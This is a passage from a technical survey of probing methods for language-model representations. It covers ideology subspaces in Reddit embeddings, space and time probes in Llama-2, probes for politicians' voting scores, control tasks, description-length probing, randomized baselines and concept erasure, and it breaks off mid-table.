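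BERT had apparently learned to recognise the outlets. In a separate experiment, it identified the correct outlet out of 73 for 80% of articles. Baly and colleagues then trained it on sets of three articles to place an article closer to one with the same politics from a different outlet than to one with different politics from the same outlet. This raised accuracy on new outlets to 51.41%, still far below the original figure. They adjusted all of BERT's weights, which gives a model more freedom to learn such shortcuts than a linear classifier has, so the fall in accuracy on Reddit could be smaller.

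Probes on newer models can have the same weakness. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses probes on a model's internal representations to detect wrong answers to questions about scientists. On a Mistral model, one type of probe reached an AUC of .867 when the questions were split at random, but only .681 when no scientist appeared in both the training and test data. Another method fell only from .846 to .824, so the size of the effect depends on the probe.

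For *The Amplifying Mirror*, Wendy Tam trained a linear probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At the layer Tam chose for steering, the probe distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets with a cross-validated AUC of .935. Tam does not mention keeping each member's tweets in a single fold, so the probe may partly identify individual politicians. It probably captures more than that, because steering the model along the probe's direction often changed the political slant of its text. But the AUC could be lower for tweets by politicians who were not in the training data.

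A probe that works on new communities may still combine several political differences. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on a single left–right axis appeared to perform reasonably well, even though such an axis can mix different concepts. A high score for separating left from right could therefore come mainly from differences in economic views, for example.

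### A test with ten forums a side

A better test would use ten left-wing and ten right-wing forums, chosen by people who have not seen the subspace. The researcher divides the forums into five groups, each with two from the left and two from the right. For each group, the researcher removes its four forums from the network, runs the search again, trains the classifier on the other 16 forums and tests it on the four. The removed forums can still be tested because projecting an embedding into the subspace does not require the network.

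The test should also use new terms. The original classifier apparently used only the terms from which the subspace was derived, although the study had set aside 200 others for its final link-prediction test. If every forum uses every term, the new classifier would have 16 × 600 = 9,600 training examples and 4 × 200 = 800 test examples in each round. The full space would then no longer have more dimensions than examples.

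These numbers overstate the evidence, because embeddings from the same forum all reflect that forum's habits. The 16 training forums have only 16 average positions, and even in 17 dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate those perfectly however we label them. Accuracy on the training forums is therefore almost no evidence about ideology. For each held-out forum, the researcher should average the classifier's probabilities over all terms and make one left-or-right decision. Five rounds produce 20 decisions, and guessing would get 15 or more of them right about 2% of the time.

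Shuffling the political labels gives a more exact baseline. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 forums into two groups of ten, and the researcher can repeat the test on a random sample of 1,000. The search does not use the labels, so only the classifier needs retraining each time. The original study had one forum on each side, which allows only one division, so it cannot use this test.

A researcher can estimate how much of the original accuracy comes from forum habits by also testing pairs of forums from the same side. Ten forums a side give 100 left–right pairs and 90 same-side pairs, and the researcher can train a classifier for each pair as Hofmann and colleagues did. If accuracy averages .95 on left–right pairs and .60 on same-side pairs, politics is a plausible explanation for most of the difference. If it averages .90 on same-side pairs, the classifiers mostly recognise individual forums.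 Same-side forums are usually closer in the network, and the search favours directions that reflect network distance, so the comparison should use pairs about equally far apart.

The researcher should run every version of the test on the ideological subspace, on random and PCA subspaces of the same size, and on the full space. The PCA must also exclude the held-out forums. This requires little computing. The running times Hofmann and colleagues report imply that one search took less than half an hour on a single graphics card, so five searches for each of the seven years would take about 15 hours.

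Testing the Trump explanation requires a separate classifier for each year. r/The_Donald cannot supply data for the earliest years because, according to Hofmann and colleagues, it first appeared in 2015. Most left-wing forums probably opposed Trump, so the comparison should be among right-wing forums. The researcher could take conservative forums that were active from 2013 to 2019 and ask raters to judge, from comments written after 2016, which supported Trump and which opposed him. The researcher would then test how well each year's classifier separates the two groups.

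If the Trump explanation is correct, accuracy in the subspace should be low in 2013 and 2014, before Trump was a candidate, and rise as left-versus-right accuracy falls. High accuracy from the start would suggest an older division among conservatives. A third classifier, separating Democratic from Republican forums, would test whether party had become the main divide instead.

There may not be ten suitable forums on each side. The dataset labels only 20 forums as explicitly Republican across all its years, and some of them did not exist in 2013. With five forums a side, there are 126 possible divisions, so a shuffling test cannot give a p-value below about .008. Such a test can detect a nearly perfect separation, but not a gradual change from one year to the next.

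## Indexical probing: recovering maps, dates, scales and networks

A classifier can test whether a subspace separates left-wing forums from right-wing ones, but much of the structure outside a text does not come in two groups. Towns have coordinates, speeches have dates, politicians are more or less conservative, and forums lie at different distances from one another in a network. An indexical probe tests for a quantity with regression, and for a set of distances by comparing them with distances in the subspace.

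### Regression and distance comparison

Let xᵢ be the projected embedding of item i, and yᵢ the quantity of interest, such as a town's latitude. Ridge regression predicts yᵢ as w · xᵢ + b. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, λ, using only the training data. Rotating the axes of the subspace does not change the predictions. A map needs two regressions, one for latitude and one for longitude.

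The usual score is R² on held-out items,

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. Suppose three towns lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and the probe predicts 25, 30 and 35. The order is right, but R² is only 1 − 450/800 ≈ .44. Many studies therefore also report Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order and is 1 here.

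Comparing distances is a stricter test of the layout as a whole. In this invented example, a two-dimensional subspace contains two towns and two lakes:

| Place | Latitude | Position in subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Southern town | 10 | (1, 0) |
| Northern town | 50 | (5, 0) |
| Southern lake | 10 | (1, 20) |
| Northern lake | 50 | (5, 20) |

Regression recovers latitude perfectly from the first coordinate. But the southern town is 20 units from the southern lake, which is at the same latitude, and only 4 units from the northern town. Distances in this subspace mostly reflect the difference between towns and lakes.

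To compare distances, the researcher computes the rank correlation between pairwise distances in the subspace and the corresponding distances in the outside data, such as a map. A hundred places give 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each place appears in 99 of them. A significance test should therefore shuffle the places rather than the pairs. The distance used for the outside data also has to suit its structure. Longitudes of 179 and −179 degrees are 2 degrees apart on the globe, but a regression on longitude treats them as 358 degrees apart.

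### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained ridge regression probes on activations from the Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the models, along with four other datasets, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Each probe used the whole activation, a vector of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The table gives held-out R² for the smallest and largest models.

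| What the probe predicted | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | .881 | .911 |
| Location of places in the United States | .799 | .864 |
| Location of places in New York City | .219 | .359 |
| Death year of historical figures | .785 | .835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | .788 | .885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | .564 | .746 |

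Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked location or date. Holding one such neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. They concluded that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model, a coherent representation of the world rather than just a large collection of superficial statistics.

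### What fixed word vectors already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, questioned that inference by running the same kind of probe on GloVe and word2vec, whose fixed vectors depend only on which words occur near one another. In the first version of the study (March 2026), R² for the latitude and longitude of 100 cities was .71 and .78 with GloVe, and .66 and .87 with word2vec. For the birth years of 194 historical figures, R² was .48 and .52 for the two models, with an average error of about 340 to 360 years. The probes could not recover the cities' population or income per head.

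Cities' similarity to ordinary words explains how this is possible. The vectors of warm cities lie closer to words such as "dengue" and "coconut", while those of cold cities lie closer to "skiing" and "chemist". A city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" correlated at −.79 with its average temperature.

Barenholtz then took the city vectors, removed the subspace spanned by one category of words, and trained the probe again. Without the 20 dimensions for country names, R² for latitude fell from .71 to .30. Without the 19 dimensions for climate words, R² for temperature fell from .47 to −.17. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered R² far less.

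These numbers are rough because the test set was a fifth of 100 cities, or only about 20. The current version of the study drops the city analysis and uses Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, with their training and test split. It also adds fastText, another method with fixed vectors.

| Representation | R², world places | R², death year |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .497 | .496 |
| word2vec | .560 | .421 |
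| fastText | .590 | .574 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | .881 | .785 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | .911 | .835 |

On this larger dataset, the ablations had much smaller effects. Removing country names lowered R² for latitude by .095, compared with .032 for random sets of similar words. Removing climate words lowered it by .019, compared with .008 for random sets. Country names still matter more than other words, but most of the geographic information lies outside these categories.

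### Leaving out whole countries and periods

A probe can reach a high R² on held-out places even if the model's activations don't encode a map. Suppose the activations had one coordinate for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The probe could learn France's average latitude from the French towns in the training data and assign it to every new French town. The activations would encode only each town's country, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the training labels.

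Leaving every French place out of the training data removes this shortcut. The probe then learns no weight for the French coordinate, so it predicts the same uninformative latitude for every French town. It can do better only if the activations also encode where France lies relative to other countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test by leaving out one country or century at a time. For each item, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of other items predicted to be closer to the item's true location than the item itself was. Random guessing gives .5. In the largest model, the error for places rose from .071 to .164 when their country was left out of the probe's training data. For historical figures, it rose only from .115 to .119 when their century was left out. The probes tended to place a left-out country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong absolute position.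 Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial representation, because the model might instead have yes/no features for regions that cross national borders.

Barenholtz held out whole continents and, for historical figures, one of five long periods at a time. The table gives R² over all predictions on the held-out data.

| Test | GloVe | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude, random split | .48 | .89 |
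| Latitude, continent left out | −.52 | −.22 |
| Longitude, random split | .55 | .89 |
| Longitude, continent left out | −.89 | −.64 |
| Death year, random split | .50 | .78 |
| Death year, period left out | −.11 | .19 |

Holding out a whole continent is a very demanding test, because a probe that has never seen the Americas must predict longitudes outside the range of its training data. Llama-2's median error for the Americas was more than 150 degrees. When only one country is held out, the probe still trains on its neighbours. The failure on continents therefore rules out a map that a linear probe can extend across an ocean, but not a more local one.

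Accuracy within groups matters too. The historical figures died over a span of almost 3,000 years, so knowing only the century of each death would give an R² of nearly 1. The probe on the smallest Llama-2 model had an R² of .78, but within a century, its ordering of people had a correlation of just .12 with the true order. Its R² therefore comes almost entirely from sorting people into broad eras.

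Llama-2's activations contain some information about places that the fixed vectors lack. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict. New probes still ordered places within a country, with correlations of .55 for latitude and .53 for longitude. After Barenholtz also removed what the fixed vectors could predict, the correlations fell to .46 and .39. For death years within a century, the same procedure reduced the correlation from .13 to .03.

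Gurnee and Tegmark can therefore still claim that Llama-2 represents location much more precisely than fixed word vectors do, and that some of its neurons affect the dates it predicts. Barenholtz can also argue that a high R² alone does not show a world model, and that such results need a comparison with fixed vectors on the same items. Larger Llama-2 models might do better on unseen continents, but Barenholtz tested none with more than 7 billion parameters.

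### Ordering texts by date

Companies that sell access to embedding models often provide only the final embedding of a text. In September 2026, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues showed in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* how to look for information about time and place without access to the model's internal activations. They choose K early and K late texts, subtract the sum of the early embeddings from the sum of the late ones, and rank all texts by their cosine similarity to the resulting vector. This vector is a semantic axis defined by dated texts instead of opposite words.

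They measured the ranking with Kendall's τ,

τ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1)),

where C is the number of pairs of texts in the right order, D the number in the wrong order and n the number of texts. If a ranking of four speeches gets one of the six pairs wrong, τ is 2 × (5 − 1)/12 ≈ .67.

The texts included State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and news articles from May 2020 to October 2025. Early and late speeches might differ in the president's party as well as in date, so Feuerstein and colleagues also analysed Republican and Democratic speeches separately. For the news, they built control axes from articles chosen at random, regardless of date, which should give a τ near zero. They conclude that the embeddings contain meaningful chronological and geographic order.

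This result does not show that a model represents time as such. A speech from 2002 mentions different people and events from one given in 1995, and averaged GloVe vectors might pick up much of that difference. The texts at the ends of the axis should not count towards τ, because they helped define the axis. A harder test would be to build the axis from speeches given before 2005 and use it to order later ones, whose people and events had no part in defining it.

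### Political scores in larger models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used regression to recover a political scale. Their outside measure was DW-NOMINATE, which places members of the US Congress between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. They asked three 7-billion-parameter models to generate a statement by each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021. They trained a separate ridge probe on each attention head, training on half of the politicians and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. The table gives rank correlations with the voting scores.

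| Model | Best head, linear probe | Best head, nonlinear probe | Average of 32 best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | .854 | .855 | .870 |
| Mistral | .846 | .838 | .864 |
| Vicuna | .861 | .872 | .885 |

These correlations are high, but party alone could account for most of them. If two parties were of equal size and their scores did not overlap, as is nearly true in recent Congresses, a probe that gave every Democrat one value and every Republican another would have a rank correlation of √.75 ≈ .87 with the true scores. The correlation within each party is therefore a much better test of whether a model represents a scale and not just party membership.

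Leaving out a whole party would be a harder test still. A probe trained only on Democrats cannot use party membership, so it would have to learn a direction that separates moderate Democrats from left-wing ones, and that direction would have to place Republicans further to the right. A random split does not test this, because both halves contain members of both parties.

Kim and colleagues tested whether probes trained on politicians transfer to news outlets. They prompted the models to write as various outlets and applied the probes without retraining them. With Llama-2, the predictions had a correlation of .798 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes must therefore detect something more general than facts about individual politicians. Shifting the activations of the predictive heads also made the models' text more liberal or more conservative.

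In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004.

| Task | Llama-2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | .854 | .881 | .833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | .415 | .667 | .458 |
| US names only | .771 | .682 | .692 |

The European scores are probably lower because members of the European Parliament appear less often in the models' mostly English training data. The age of the data is not the main reason, since US Congresses from the same years gave correlations of .80 to .87. A parliament with several political groups is better suited to leaving one group out, because the others still cover much of the scale.

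In the third row, the models' only task was to reverse the letters of a US politician's name. Much of the political information was still present, so the probes partly detect what a model associates with a name, whether or not it is writing about politics. However, the heads that best predicted US scores were largely the ones that best predicted European scores. The two rankings correlated at .85 to .92, compared with .48 to .62 when one of the tasks was reversing names.

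A direction that predicts voting scores may not influence every political task. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered a model along such directions. According to Nourji's summary, the directions transferred to detecting political bias but not to simulating voting preferences.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (June 2026) tests whether a probe can identify a politician's party from Llama 3.1 8B's representations of their tweets. Wendy Tam's probe did little better than chance in the earliest layers, but its AUC passed .92 by layer 14. At layer 18, the trained direction reached .935, while the difference between the average Republican and Democratic representations reached only .715. Tam interprets this gap as evidence that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But the higher score also came from a single direction, so the gap could also arise because the trained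 probe gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to party.

Tam then changed the activations at layer 18 while the model completed 150 political prompts. The changes amounted to 15–30% of an activation's length. The model described Medicare for All as more equitable when Tam pushed the activations to the left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam pushed them to the right. A question about which car to buy produced no partisan difference. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians.

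Some examples don't fit the label "partisan direction". Pushes in both directions produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and a push to the left produced a warning against adding seats to the Supreme Court, a policy with mostly Democratic support. Removing the direction left a conservative slant in the completion about Medicare for All. The direction clearly affects political text, but it does not control a model's position on each issue. Tam's labels are the parties themselves, so neither party can be left out of the training data. The comparable test would leave out all tweets on certain issues or from certain years, to see whether the probe has learned more than each party's current talking points.

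### Relations as distances and directions

Some external structures, such as family trees, are networks with several kinds of link. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, tested whether distances in a subspace can represent which things are related, and directions can represent how. Suppose a model reads "The cup is left of the lamp. The book is above the cup." A suitable subspace might place the cup at (0, 0), the lamp at (1, 0) and the book at (0, 1). The cup is 1 unit from both the lamp and the book, to which the text relates it directly. The lamp and the book, related only through the cup, are about 1.41 units apart. The direction from cup to lamp means "right of", and that from cup to book means "above".

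The polar probe learns a matrix B that maps activations into such a subspace. For items i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes

δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ).

The length of δᵢⱼ should reflect the number of steps between the items in the network. Its direction should match a learned vector pᵣ, where r is the type of relation. Training minimises

(1 − ρ) + λ × average of (cos(δᵢⱼ, pᵣ) − tᵢⱼᵣ)².

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, in a form that training can optimise. The target tᵢⱼᵣ is 1 if relation r holds from i to j, −1 if it holds in reverse and 0 otherwise.

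Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote descriptions of five kinds of structure: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. They shuffled the sentences, added a list of all the items in a fixed order at the end, and took the activations from that list. Without these steps, related items would tend to appear close together in the text, and the probe might detect only that. For each kind, they trained the probe on 30 structures and tested it on 50 new ones.

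In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation reached about .80 for distances and about .50 to .70 for relation types. Both were close to zero in a model with random weights. A subspace of about 32 dimensions was enough for most of this performance. Pushing activations along the learned directions also changed how likely the model was to correctly answer questions about the structure.

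Fixed word vectors cannot explain these results, though they might explain a map of cities. A cup may be left of a lamp in one description and right of it in another, but the GloVe vector for "cup" is the same in both, so the model has to work out the arrangement from the text. Family trees are a partial exception, because first names indicate gender and hence part of the relation.

Testing with names that never appeared in training is the counterpart here to leaving out a country. It checks whether a probe has only learned where certain objects tend to go. Scores fell modestly with new wordings for the relations, such as "leftward of" for "to the left of", and much more with new names, though even then they stayed well above chance. Scores also fell as the structures grew. For metro maps and social interactions, adding two items cut the score for relation types by more than half.

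Straight directions cannot represent every relation exactly. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol are sisters, and "sister of" is always the same step, p. Going from Ann to Beth to Carol then adds up to 2p, but going directly from Ann to Carol should be p. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore assigned no direction to siblings and used only the distances between them.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues found similar directions in a Llama 3.2 model from sentences labelled with spatial relations. In a small PCA subspace, the vector for "above and right" was about 7 degrees from the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". In the full space the angle was 67 degrees. The directions therefore combine approximately by addition within the subspace, but the full vectors for the combined relations also contain much that the sum does not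 capture.

### What a label-free subspace would have to show

All these studies used labels to find their directions. Gurnee and Tegmark, Barenholtz, and Kim and colleagues trained on coordinates, dates or voting scores, and Tam trained on party labels. The polar probe needed the complete network behind every training description. Feuerstein and colleagues needed the fewest labels, since they used dates or places only to choose the texts at the ends of an axis. Hofmann and colleagues used the links between forums to guide their search, but no political labels.

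One experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark comes closer to interpreting a subspace found without labels. They projected the activations onto the leading PCA directions and only then trained the regression. As they kept more directions, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². Recovering the order of places and dates therefore took fewer directions than predicting their exact values. The first few directions mostly separated types of entity, like the towns and lakes in the example above.

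For the Reddit subspace, the researcher could adapt the earlier test with ten forums on each side. Raters would score each forum from far left to far right. The researcher would hold out a whole kind of forum, such as all far-left forums or all forums about Britain, instead of four forums at a time. They would then train a ridge regression on the remaining forums and check how well it predicts the held-out scores and whether it orders forums correctly within each side.

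To match the supervised results, the subspace would need an R² close to that of a ridge probe trained on the full embeddings. If the full space gives .60 and the subspace .55, the subspace retains nearly all the political information that a linear probe can use. As in the classifier test, the same number of PCA directions must do clearly worse. The averaged GloVe vectors of the words around each political term must also do clearly worse, because otherwise the result doesn't require contextualized embeddings.

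The researcher should also compare distances in the subspace with differences in the raters' scores. Distances in the Reddit network would be a poor substitute, because the search used that network's links. Waller and Anderson's partisan scores would be too, because they come from similar data on who comments where. A match with either might show only that the search had learned which forums share users.

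## Checking that a probe result is real and that the model uses it

A high probe score can mislead because a flexible probe may have memorized the labels, an untrained network may give nearly the same score, or the model may encode the information without using it. Control experiments address the first two problems. To find out whether the model uses a subspace, a researcher has to change the subspace and measure the effect on the model's output.

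### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one tag at random, which it kept in every sentence. "Boot" might always count as an adverb and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing the tag that goes with it. Selectivity is then

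accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results for three probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the large network also learned most of the arbitrary ones. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

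Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) than on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which helps it predict the part of speech.

That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their arbitrary tags easier to predict, so a high control score is not due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite.

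The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the way to check whether accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity. Researchers do not always run this check unprompted; Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) added random-label controls to their study of Llama embeddings, *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, after a reviewer asked for them.

The arbitrary labels have to be ones a probe could predict using the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from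 position. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of .284 AUC for Llama and .263 for Qwen, so they detect more than position.

In the Reddit study, the probe may be taking a shortcut by recognising individual forums. A control for this assigns each forum to a random political camp, the same one for every term, so a probe can succeed on new terms only by recognising the forum. Like the earlier test with shuffled political labels, this control needs several forums on each side.

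### Description length

Accuracy also hides how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. Alice has the embeddings and their labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ), the labels cost

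−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

bits. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the cost of conveying it has to count too.

The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. Alice uses that probe to compress the next block, and then both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until all the labels have been sent.

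Suppose Alice has to send 1,000 labels, each naming one of two camps. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. She sends the first 100 labels in 100 bits and, to keep the example short, uses a single probe trained on them for the other 900. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of .9, those 900 need about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the labels were arbitrary, a probe trained on 100 examples might give each correct label only .6, and the total would be about 763 bits. The code for the arbitrary labels is longer even if a probe trained on all 1,000 would fit both sets equally well.

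Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors that don't yet depend on context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code, real tags | Code, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

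At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but the arbitrary tags needed a much longer code. Accuracy was misleading for eight of the ten probe designs tested at this layer, while the real tags had the shorter code for all ten.

A probe needs fewer examples to learn in a small subspace, which tends to shorten the code length. The ideological subspace should therefore be compared with random and PCA subspaces of the same size on this measure too.

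### Results that also appear in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

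Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomized networks as well. If b of B randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

(1 + b) / (B + 1).

Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value just below .05, and 100 for one just below .01.

They first tried this with probes for the sentiment of film reviews, comparing BERT with 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

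They also repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test with places worldwide on Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time they kept the trained input vectors and randomized only the layers above. The input vectors alone gave an R² of about .45, which fell to about .38 after the random layers. The trained layers raised R² only slightly above the input's level. They did better than the random layers, and the difference was significant by the end of the model. So most of the place information in this small model came from its input vectors, which fits Barenholtz's results with GloVe and word2vec word vectors.

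Label-free methods have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. They had a language model describe the features and scored each description by how well it predicted where its feature was active.

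In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the input vectors with fresh noise at every word, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The features did differ. In the randomized networks, features at every depth typically responded to one or a few specific words. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that a method has found something the model learned, though they accept that some features clearly reflect learning.

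Other measures separate trained from untrained networks better. In ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov found part-of-speech accuracies of 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights above the input, but the codes were 192 kilobits long with the trained weights and 294 kilobits long with the random ones. Hernandez and Andreas found that an untrained BERT needed 14 dimensions to encode part of speech in its first layer, while the trained model needed 5. The untrained model's accuracy was also considerably lower.

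### Which control answers which doubt

For the ideological subspace, each doubt calls for a different control:

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe could fit any labels | Shuffle the political camps separately for each term |
| The probe recognises individual forums | Give each forum one random camp for all terms |
| The search would find a similar subspace in any data | Reassign the embeddings among the forums and rerun the search |
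| The result does not depend on BERT's training | Rerun everything on BERT with random weights |
| The surrounding words explain the result without BERT | Average their GloVe vectors |
| The result came from a lucky run | Repeat the search with other random seeds |

With the first control, accuracy on new terms should stay at chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task about whether a count is odd or even, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

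An untrained BERT might well produce a subspace that separates left-wing from right-wing forums, because its embedding of "abortion" would still mix in the surrounding words, which differ between the forums. The indexical reading would still hold, since the language in the embeddings would identify the forum, but the result would count against the stronger claim that BERT learned to represent ideology.

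Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the embeddings as a possible control. This control would be useless for the Reddit method, whose search learns its own rotation and can undo the random one.

In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) trained each probe 50 times to judge how much scores vary by luck, and compared the averages using 99% confidence intervals. They also replaced parts of the embeddings with noise to find where information is encoded. When they gave averaged GloVe vectors random directions but kept their lengths, the AUC of a probe for sentence length fell from .948 to .548, which is still above chance, so the vector lengths alone carry some information. Randomizing only the lengths of the projections in the ideological subspace would show whether the political probe relies on those lengths.

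### Removing a subspace or a property

Even a result that passes every control shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses a subspace, a researcher can remove it partway through the computation and let the model finish. If the columns of B are unit-length axes at right angles to one another, then

x′ = x − BBᵀ(x − x̄)

replaces the part of activation x in the subspace with its average and leaves the rest unchanged. This needs no labels, so it works for a subspace from a label-free search. If the model's predictions change much more than when the researcher removes random subspaces with the same share of the variance, the model probably uses the subspace.

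Amnesic probing removes as much information about a labelled property as it can from a model's representations, then measures how the model's predictions change. One way to remove the information is iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

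Closed-form erasure reaches a similar goal in one calculation. The best-known method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It relies on the fact that if two groups have the same average embedding, a linear probe can't achieve a lower log loss than one that ignores the embeddings. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, LEACE computes

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction is a number that says how far to move each embedding along δ. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so after the move their averages coincide. Of all linear ways to achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance.

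These methods remove only what a linear probe can detect. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) illustrates this limit with a related method, applied to gender bias in BERT. Removal reduced a linear probe's accuracy from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. But words with a male or female bias still tended to have neighbours with the same bias. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from .638 to .601. A later layer of a model could still use this pattern.

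Removing a subspace does not necessarily remove the property it encodes. The complement of the ideological subspace still contains political information, so if BERT's predictions stayed the same without the subspace, BERT might still get that information from the complement.

### BERT without three or four dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas tested whether BERT relies on the small subspaces they had found with labels. A three-dimensional subspace distinguished kinds of verb, such as singular from plural forms, and a four-dimensional one did the same for nouns. They removed one subspace at a time from BERT's last layer, so that the removal affected only the final step, which turns an embedding into word probabilities.

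The test sentences had the form "The author that the senators hurt is okay", in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and its verb. The test masked either the subject or the verb and compared the model's probabilities for the correct and incorrect forms, such as "author" and "authors".

Removing the noun subspace substantially reduced BERT's preference for the correct noun but barely affected its choice of verb. Removing the verb subspace had the opposite effect. BERT also still knew which kind of word belonged in each gap:

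| | Nothing removed | Verb subspace removed | Noun subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
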